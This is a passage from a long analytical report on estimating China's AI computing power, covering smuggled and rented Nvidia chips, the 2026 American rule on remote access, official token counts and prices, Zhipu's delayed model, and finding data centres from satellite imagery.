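The fairly close agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share data and methods. ChinaTalk used CNAS's median for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as an H100, although about a third of them were the much slower A100 in CNAS's model. Epoch took its ranges for sellers and sales per seller from CNAS, and all three groups relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch's diversion estimate is the most independent part, but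 it uses the Supermicro case, as does ChinaTalk, which raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when news of the case broke.

Epoch's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, although it includes only 23% more chips. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chips. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

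China's official total of about 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025 provides a rough check that doesn't rely on any smuggling case. ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and Chinese-made chips account for all but about 230,000 H100e of that total, which is well below all the medians for both years. But ChinaTalk's intervals for those two sources are wide enough that the remainder could be anywhere from zero to about 650,000, and Chinese officials may not have counted every smuggled chip. The check gives some reason to doubt the top of Epoch's interval, where smuggling would have supplied most of China's compute, but it does little to narrow the range below that.

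### Tracing shipments, shell companies and listings

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched official documents for signs of smuggled chips. In September 2026 it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

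The 50 shipments are worth about 0.5% as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because its procurement records cover only about six months and it counted only chips that the documents named. But Hsu's shipping papers described chips as "adapter modules", and sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Shipment records can therefore show which routes and companies some smugglers use, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

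University purchases are hard to spot for a different reason. According to C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026), buyers often include a few restricted chips in a large order that covers many products and vendors. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handle the sale. One state research institute bought four A100s as part of a communications platform from a company that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor.

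A language model seems well suited to reading thousands of such contracts in Chinese and picking out product names. For an earlier investigation with the *New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. It also found, in trade records, a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan and send similar ones onward. C4ADS doesn't say whether it used AI tools. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, describes an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records that traced 374 companies, including shell companies and middlemen. WireScreen sells software for this kind of work, so its report is also an advertisement, not an independent test of accuracy.

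Some entries in C4ADS's fact sheet could lead an automated reader to overcount chips. Shanghai Maritime University had requested bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. An entry for Peking University's medical campus includes restricted networking equipment, which is relevant to smuggling but should be left out of a chip count. A program that searched for Nvidia product names would find both entries and might add them to the total.

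A fair test would run the tool on records from cases in which a court has established what happened and count how many of those cases it finds. The test would also have to measure how often the tool wrongly links companies with similar names, because clerks write Chinese company names in English in different ways. Even a good result would apply only to smuggling that left a readable record. An analyst could still learn something by running the tool on the same kind of documents every quarter. A sudden fall in the number of chips named would show that buyers had changed their behaviour, but not whether they had stopped buying or stopped recording their purchases.

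Online listings, by contrast, may show more chips than exist. CNAS's researchers searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. These averages implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several resellers can advertise the same stock, and a seller can advertise chips he only hopes to obtain once he finds a buyer. Software that compares photographs and wording could remove some duplicates, but it couldn't show whether a seller had the chips.

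ChinaTalk credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the rented-chip part of its count. Such a tool can write a simulation in minutes, but the analyst still has to supply the input ranges, which are even less certain for rented chips than for smuggled ones.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, Indonesia or the United States. Customs records show the chips entering the country where the data centre is, but not who uses them.

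ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 1,026,000 H100e by renting chips abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started from clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres elsewhere in Asia, Europe and the United States, based on tender documents and other reports, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in Epoch's study, and ChinaTalk has no better way of measuring it than Epoch does.

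The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's figures imply a share of more than a third. Estimates of China's stock and its 2026 purchases suggest roughly 2.3 to 2.8 million H100e at home by the end of that year. If that is right, a 24% share means 700,000 to 900,000 rented H100e, which is within ChinaTalk's range, though the institute may have used a different total.

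Cloud companies could narrow this range considerably, but when ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies with headquarters in China, none would say. Even less is known about smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A total would also depend on what the companies chose to disclose. For example, a customer may reserve 10,000 chips all year and use half of them, or rent 10,000 for a single month. A subsidiary in Singapore may also rent chips for a parent in Beijing.

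It also matters whether customers can use rented chips for large training runs, and they probably can. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that many Chinese laboratories have trained models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. According to ChinaTalk, large runs probably aren't possible because data would take too long to travel to and from China, but this seems mistaken. During training, the chips have to exchange results quickly with one another, so if they are all in the same data centre, the distance to Beijing matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

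Rented chips also make it harder to interpret evidence from the models themselves. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The US bars the export of those chips to China. If DePue is right, the companies used either smuggled chips or rented ones, and the model files don't show which.

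### The new American rule on rentals

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting chips, which took effect three days later. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, which is low enough for the rule to cover any cluster that could train a frontier model. It is also less than a thousandth of the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

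The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other main terms. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports its shipments every month. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers renting through a middleman, where a data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

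A change in BIS's legal position makes past rentals harder to estimate. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that supplying chips for rental to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. Data centre operators who might have described their old contracts to a researcher now have a legal reason not to.

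The rule's first effects appeared within days. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud would buy to serve ByteDance. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody has reported a cancelled deal. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese laboratories' remote access to chips. If he is right, the rule would make out of date a forecast the Institute for Progress published a month earlier, that rented chips would reach 31% of China's compute by the end of 2027.

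The rule could also give American officials the data that ChinaTalk couldn't get. Chip suppliers must now keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, and a data centre's refusal to provide information counts as a warning sign. Licence applications from existing operators should show which Chinese companies rent chips and how many they rent. Malaysia's government also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Outside researchers will benefit only if governments publish some of this information.

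Customer records will be least complete for the customers who most want to avoid them. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China, although the insiders expect this to be risky and large clusters to be hard to find. If some succeed, their chips will disappear from the records while remaining in use, and officials who rely on those records will overestimate the fall in rented compute.

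## Reading spending, prices and token volumes

A Chinese developer that hides where it rents its chips still has to sell its models, and its suppliers and customers publish figures. Analysts can use those figures to estimate how much compute a country needs, then compare that estimate with counts of the compute it has. But companies and governments publish the figures mostly to impress investors and customers, and they rarely define what they count.

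### Capital spending and chip rents

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% on the year before. All four report their spending every quarter, so a foreign analyst's figures are never more than a few months old. The totals don't separate chips from buildings, though, and Amazon's include warehouses.

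The Chinese figures are harder to interpret. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered roughly $34 billion of workstation cards from Nvidia, but they may end up paying for only $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion worth.

The same money also buys different numbers of chips at different times. When mainland dealers' prices for an eight-chip H200 server tripled in a year, the number of chips $1 billion would buy fell from about 27,000 to 9,000. A company that doubled its budget over that year would still have bought a third fewer chips. Beijing was holding up H200s in Hong Kong, so the dealers' prices weren't evidence of a worldwide shortage.

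Developers that rent chips record the cost as a running expense, so it doesn't appear in capital spending. An analyst can estimate the number of chips rented by dividing the annual bill by the hourly rent per chip and by the 8,760 hours in a year. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would rent about 5,700 chips for a year at $3 an hour each, or half as many at $6. Published rents mostly cover short rentals, while large developers tend to sign long contracts at private prices. A rise in published rents therefore shows that spare chips are scarce, but is weak evidence of what the biggest users pay.

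### What a token count measures

China publishes a national total for the tokens that AI models process each day. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives the starting point, and *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports the official figures up to March. There are two figures for June. WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026) attributes the larger one to the National Data Administration. The smaller one comes from CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry.

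| Date | Tokens per day |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | about 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 (National Data Administration) | over 500 trillion |
| June 2026 (CCID) | over 175 trillion |

The two figures for June differ by a factor of nearly three. The larger has more support. The National Bureau of Statistics spoke in July of "several hundred trillion", and CAICT, another institute under the industry ministry, also put the figure at about 500 trillion. Nobody has explained the difference, but the bodies may count different providers. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in November that his agency would improve the standards for counting and billing tokens, which suggests that providers may not all count them the same way.

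Even a perfect token count would combine the input tokens a model processes with the output tokens it generates. Each output token takes far more chip time. Agents use many input tokens because they repeatedly retrieve information, reread context and process the results of their tools, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The national total can therefore multiply without any more people using AI.

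The total is also surprisingly large compared with estimates of worldwide use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers worldwide handled 40 quadrillion tokens in a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. China's June figure alone is 5.8 billion a second. Both could be right, since the world estimate covers an earlier quarter and use has been growing about tenfold a year, but only if China handled roughly a third to a half of the world's tokens.

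A simpler mistake is to compare a company's monthly token count with a daily national one. 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*, reports that China Telecom processed over 120 trillion tokens in October. That is about 4 trillion a day, less than 1% of the national total. A hurried reader could compare the monthly figure with the national 140 trillion a day for March and conclude that one operator handles most of the country's AI.

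Chinese newspapers often quote OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the last full week of November, the Chinese models on its ranking processed 166 trillion tokens and the American ones 14 trillion, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). One DeepSeek model accounted for 100 trillion. The twelve-to-one ratio reflects usage by developers who shop around for cheap models. By May, Google alone was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 730 trillion a week, nearly three times OpenRouter's worldwide total for that November week.

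### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

In April 2026 one ChinaTalk writer estimated how many chips China needs, while a colleague counted how many it has. They didn't compare numbers until they had finished, and both got roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

ChinaTalk starts its demand estimate with inference, estimating the work involved in each use of AI and converting it to chips. The largest item is companies that build models into their own software. OpenAI had disclosed that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion, which makes at least 290 trillion. ChinaTalk assumes that an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so this work would occupy about 41,000 chips all year. It then guesses at the other American providers and puts Chinese demand at 40% of the American total, or 50,000 H100e, with a plausible range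 of 20,000 to 70,000. It adds 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, its least confident figure. The total for all inference is 237,000 H100e running day and night.

Chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time.

Training needs a different calculation because it happens in bursts. DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. ChinaTalk raises that figure by half, reasoning that Chinese laboratories gain from looking efficient, then scales it up to cover about twenty developers and various smaller uses. This gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip works for four months a year at 80% use, it supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 chips.

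The last step allows for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is in use:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 (before rounding)

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

ChinaTalk bases its 20% utilization rate on conversations and on ranges other people have proposed, and it considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. Its calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the rate as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 chips it divides by that rate already include idle ones. The number to divide is the average number of chips in use at a given moment over the year, which is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training. The last column of the table makes this correction.

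| Share of fleet in use | ChinaTalk's method | Counting idle time once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

The match with the supply count is therefore weak evidence for either number, because any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have agreed with the demand estimate at some rate ChinaTalk considers plausible. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

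The supply count also includes about one million H100e rented abroad, but the low use rate is meant for chips that China has bought and not yet put to work. Companies have little reason to leave rented chips idle. If the rented chips were in use 55% of the time, they would provide about twice as much compute as ChinaTalk thinks all of China needs, leaving no work for the 1.8 million chips at home. So either Chinese companies rent far fewer chips than the supply count assumes, or they need far more compute than ChinaTalk estimates. The second seems likely for training at least, because the estimate is scaled from a 2024 model and Chinese developers have since moved on to much larger ones.

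Official token counts don't settle the matter because they don't fit the estimates of available chips. At 0.8 million tokens an hour each, 237,000 chips would process 4.6 trillion tokens a day, but the official figure for March was 140 trillion. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article calculated that 140 trillion would take 7.3 million H100 equivalents. At the same rate, June's 500 trillion would take 26 million, more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk gives for the world's high-end AI compute.

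The conversion rate must be wrong for most of these tokens. Epoch AI modelled the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips, roughly 8.5 million H100e, serving a large Chinese model. Its results imply that these chips could process between 65 billion and 180 billion input and output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. At those speeds, China's 500 trillion tokens a day would need only 270,000 to 760,000 H100e running constantly, though older and Chinese-made chips would do worse. Depending on the conversion rate, the same token count can therefore imply as few as 270,000 H100e or as many as 26 million.

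Token growth is also a poor guide to chip growth. Between December and June, the official token count rose fivefold while the official computing total rose 37%. Broader counting, smaller models and better software may each explain part of the difference. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a Chinese system, Mooncake, that uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write responses, and serves 75% more requests on the same hardware.

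### Prices, revenue and prospectuses

CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan (about $2) in 2026. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports these figures without a unit, presumably a million tokens. Typical foreign models launched in 2026 averaged 117.8 yuan.

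Multiplying price by volume gives a quick check. If China sold 500 trillion tokens a day at 13.46 yuan per million, it would earn about 2.5 trillion yuan a year, or $370 billion. The country's market for corporate AI agents was worth 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). Most of the tokens must be free, discounted or used internally by the companies that count them.

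Revenue is a better measure than token volume of what customers think a model is worth, and it grows much more slowly. China Telecom's token volume rose about fifteenfold between the start of the year and October, while its revenue from what it calls intelligent services was up a little over 70% on the year before. Revenue is still a weak measure of capability, since a company with a large sales force can earn more from a weaker model.

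A developer that sells shares has to publish a prospectus, which sets out its revenue, losses and research costs, usually with audited accounts. In June 2026 the Chinese securities regulator widened a listing route for companies that don't yet make a profit, and the Shanghai exchange issued a guideline for developers of large models, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Where a prospectus lists compute spending separately, an analyst can convert it to chips, as with Moonshot's $150 million. Subsidised compute makes this estimate too low. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. If a developer pays half the market rent, it has twice as many chips as an analyst would estimate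 using the market rate.

### Why prices rise and access shrinks

A price rise can mean that chips have become scarcer, that customers want more, or that a company has decided to stop selling cheaply. Token volumes help to distinguish these causes. If providers had lost chips while demand stayed the same, they would be selling fewer tokens at higher prices. In China, prices doubled while volumes roughly quadrupled, which suggests that demand rose. CAICT also found that foreign prices rose sharply, so American export controls can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI expects tight supply everywhere, because it estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the world's capacity to produce them 3.4-fold.

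The House committees prefer the third explanation. They argue that Beijing kept prices low to make foreign customers dependent and that a "monetization phase" has begun, and they cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. These are good evidence of a new commercial strategy, but they don't explain why prices also doubled for customers inside China. The committees were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese models.

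The average price can also rise because the products have changed. Moonshot raised its price by 58% on the day it released Kimi K2.6, according to another reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, and its founder argued that agents use far more compute per task. An analyst should therefore follow the price of one unchanged model over time. Customers may also switch models when prices rise. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* treats DeepSeek's growth in October as remarkable because the company had raised the prices of its flagship models in August. But the growth was in V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's lighter line, so some customers may have been avoiding the increase.

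Companies short of chips can ration access instead of raising prices, usually by limiting all heavy or free users. Restrictions imposed for other reasons are not evidence of a shortage. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's best models.

### Zhipu's late model

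Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model had not been released. One Reuters source attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said that the new American rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

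The rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing rentals were still in their grace period. Zhipu is also less exposed to it than some rivals. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu has been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips.

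The distillation explanation is also incomplete. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so slow the smaller releases between flagships. A loss of compute mainly affects pretraining, the long first stage that a new flagship needs. If safeguards were Zhipu's main problem, its smaller releases should have suffered first. But on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the flagship, with about 3 trillion, was late. This looks more like trouble in pretraining, either because Zhipu was already short of chips or because a run at four times the previous size went wrong. No source has reported a failed run, but a company would be unlikely to announce one.

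The delay is uncertain, since Zhipu never announced a date and the November plan comes from two anonymous people. One of them also said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so a December launch would be only a short delay.

Moonshot would be a better test of the compute explanation. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next is due around January 2027. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, and that Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. If Moonshot misses January while developers that train on Chinese chips keep to their schedules, lost compute becomes the likely cause. If those developers slip too, the distillation safeguards become a more plausible cause, though the same person says they have also slowed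 Moonshot. Zhipu has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so its next annual accounts may show whether its spending on compute fell, stayed level or rose without producing a model.

People who talk to reporters about such delays have their own motives. A Chinese developer may prefer to blame Washington for an engineering failure, and American companies want to show that their safeguards work. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have also given investors their own account, telling them to expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

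### Reading American laboratories from abroad

A Chinese analyst has much better commercial data on the United States than an American analyst has on China. The four large cloud and internet companies publish their spending every quarter, Google has disclosed its token volume, and OpenAI has described its largest customers. ChinaTalk had to estimate Chinese demand from OpenAI's disclosure because Chinese companies publish so little about theirs.

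These figures show how much compute American companies are building, but not which laboratory gets it. OpenAI and Anthropic are private and rent much of their capacity, so the companies they rent from include it in their own totals. Outsiders have still tried to estimate how the compute is divided. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

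Figures on companies' own use of AI may be more revealing. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per person per day. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 of every 26 were input tokens, which leaves around a million output tokens per person per day. A foreign analyst could take that as a sign that AI is doing a large share of Meta's programming, but not that the work is good.

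Prices are more ambiguous. By CAICT's measure, foreign models cost almost nine times as much as Chinese ones. A Chinese official could conclude that American models are better, that they cost more to run, or that American companies have higher profit margins. The same official might read about the OpenRouter rankings in the Chinese press and believe that China dominates the world's use of AI. Delays in American releases are also easy to misread from abroad, because a laboratory may be holding back a finished model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

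### Extracting and forecasting the series with AI

Language models can collect these figures from hundreds of Chinese and English bulletins far faster than a person can, but it is difficult to work out what each number refers to. On 17 November, CCTV reported that "the latest data" showed more than 500 trillion tokens a day, apparently the June figure. A blue book published that month at the Wuzhen internet conference still gave the March figure of 140 trillion. A program that dated each figure by its article's publication date would show a steep rise to August and a sharp fall in November.

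A useful tool would record each number's measurement date, period covered, issuing body and unit in separate fields, and leave a field blank if the source doesn't give that information. It could then flag three things for a person to check: the two conflicting figures for June, China Telecom's monthly total, and CAICT's price, which has no unit. It could also detect when ten newspaper stories repeat one press release.

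Forecasting is harder to improve because the official series is short. Daily tokens rose 40% between December and March. Extending that trend would have predicted about 200 trillion tokens for June, close to CCID's figure and well under half of the National Data Administration's. Extending the growth from December to June gives about 2,500 trillion a day by the end of 2026, and extending the growth from March to June gives about 6,400 trillion. A language model can produce any of these projections, but to choose between them an analyst needs to know whether the spring jump came from agents or from a change in what officials count.

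## Finding data centres, including hidden ones

Token counts and prices don't show where a country's chips are, or whether the government keeps some of them out of the statistics. To find out, analysts look for the data centres that house them.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI treaties. That is roughly as much power as 120,000 American homes use. Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it from the building is easy to spot.

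### What a large cluster looks like from above

Three features visible in satellite images distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of AI data centres. The first is cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The other two are rows of diesel generators for power cuts and a nearby substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

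Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show a fan, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less let an analyst count the fans. Thermal images can help show whether the equipment is running. SatVu, which sells such images, told DataCentreNews UK that it can capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

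Documents provide some details that images can't. In the United States, operators need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits list the number and capacity of the machines. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find and search local permit databases, and language models to look for company statements, though its staff still search some records by hand. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* warns that applicants may use terms such as "technology campus" and "flex space" instead of "data centre", and recommends looking for new substations and unusually large power requirements.

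Announcements can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that images of the Khazna site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Tennessee contradict the announced timelines and permits.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity in two steps. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

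IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, excluding lighting and cooling. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversions that is about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

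Few sites can be checked this well. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, such as a known number of chips, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. It also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

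Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, even though it wasn't designed to fool satellites.

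### Huawei's site at Horinger

Inferring a data centre's chips from its power is harder in China, as a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, dates the start of each building's operation from small details in satellite images, such as whether fans are spinning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan has coloured fringes and a stationary one doesn't.

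| Date | Building and evidence | Total IT power | Total H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Building 1: complete, coloured fringes on fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4: complete, coloured fringes, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5: complete, coloured fringes | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2: completion filing in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
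| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6: under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 |

In March 2026 Building 4 already had its cooling towers. Epoch AI didn't count it, because a crane still stood over the building and its towers gave off no water vapour, unlike some of those on Building 1. Someone who counted towers as soon as they appeared would have credited Huawei with the building's chips at least two months early.

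The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumes a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so an analyst who assumed the buildings held H100s would have estimated 130,000 H100e from the same 170 MW, 60% too many.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure helps compare the two countries' largest known sites, but Huawei did not hide Horinger. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the local government announced the September filing.

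Epoch AI first learns of most data centres from news, company announcements or an earlier database. Its own database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. So researchers had probably still not located about half of the world's AI compute, though few of its owners were trying to hide it. Much of the rest could be in sites smaller than 100 MW that no newspaper has written about.

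### Software that searches for construction

Software could in principle examine every image of a country, including places that nobody has mentioned. The largest public effort to build such software is SMART, a programme of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, which chose heavy construction as its first use. Kitware, one of the contractors, writes in its *GeoWATCH Overview* that five teams had to search areas of about 1,000 square kilometres over eight years of images for events such as the construction of buildings larger than 8,000 square metres. The test material was 100,000 images of 27 regions, covering 90,000 square kilometres, according to ActuIA's *Focus on SMART, IARPA’s program to identify and monitor large-scale construction*. In the same article, the programme's director, Jack Cooper, explained why construction is hard to recognise: "It's an activity. It's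 not just one object, not just one change."

The teams had to find the sites and label the phase that each had reached. *WATCH Wide Area Terrestrial Change Hypercube* (2024), a paper on one of the resulting systems, calls the first task "broad area search". The satellite company BlackSky later built a construction detector that works on sequences of ten images. *Smartflow* (2025) shows sites that the detector outlined in Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, but an agency can't estimate from selected examples how many sites the detector would miss.

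SMART tested for construction in general, so even a perfect score would not show whether the software could pick out a data centre. Its size threshold would also exclude smaller data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100e fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, which is a quarter of SMART's minimum. A cluster of 100,000 H100e in a single building would probably exceed the minimum.

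Researchers have been trying to detect data centres specifically since at least 2016, when Buskirk trained a classifier on Landsat images (*Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*), whose pixels are far too large to show cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which provides more relevant error figures. It found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 MW and missed all four that drew less (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

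Four misses is a small sample, and a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. But cooling gives a physical reason to expect a detection limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100e can use the sort of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

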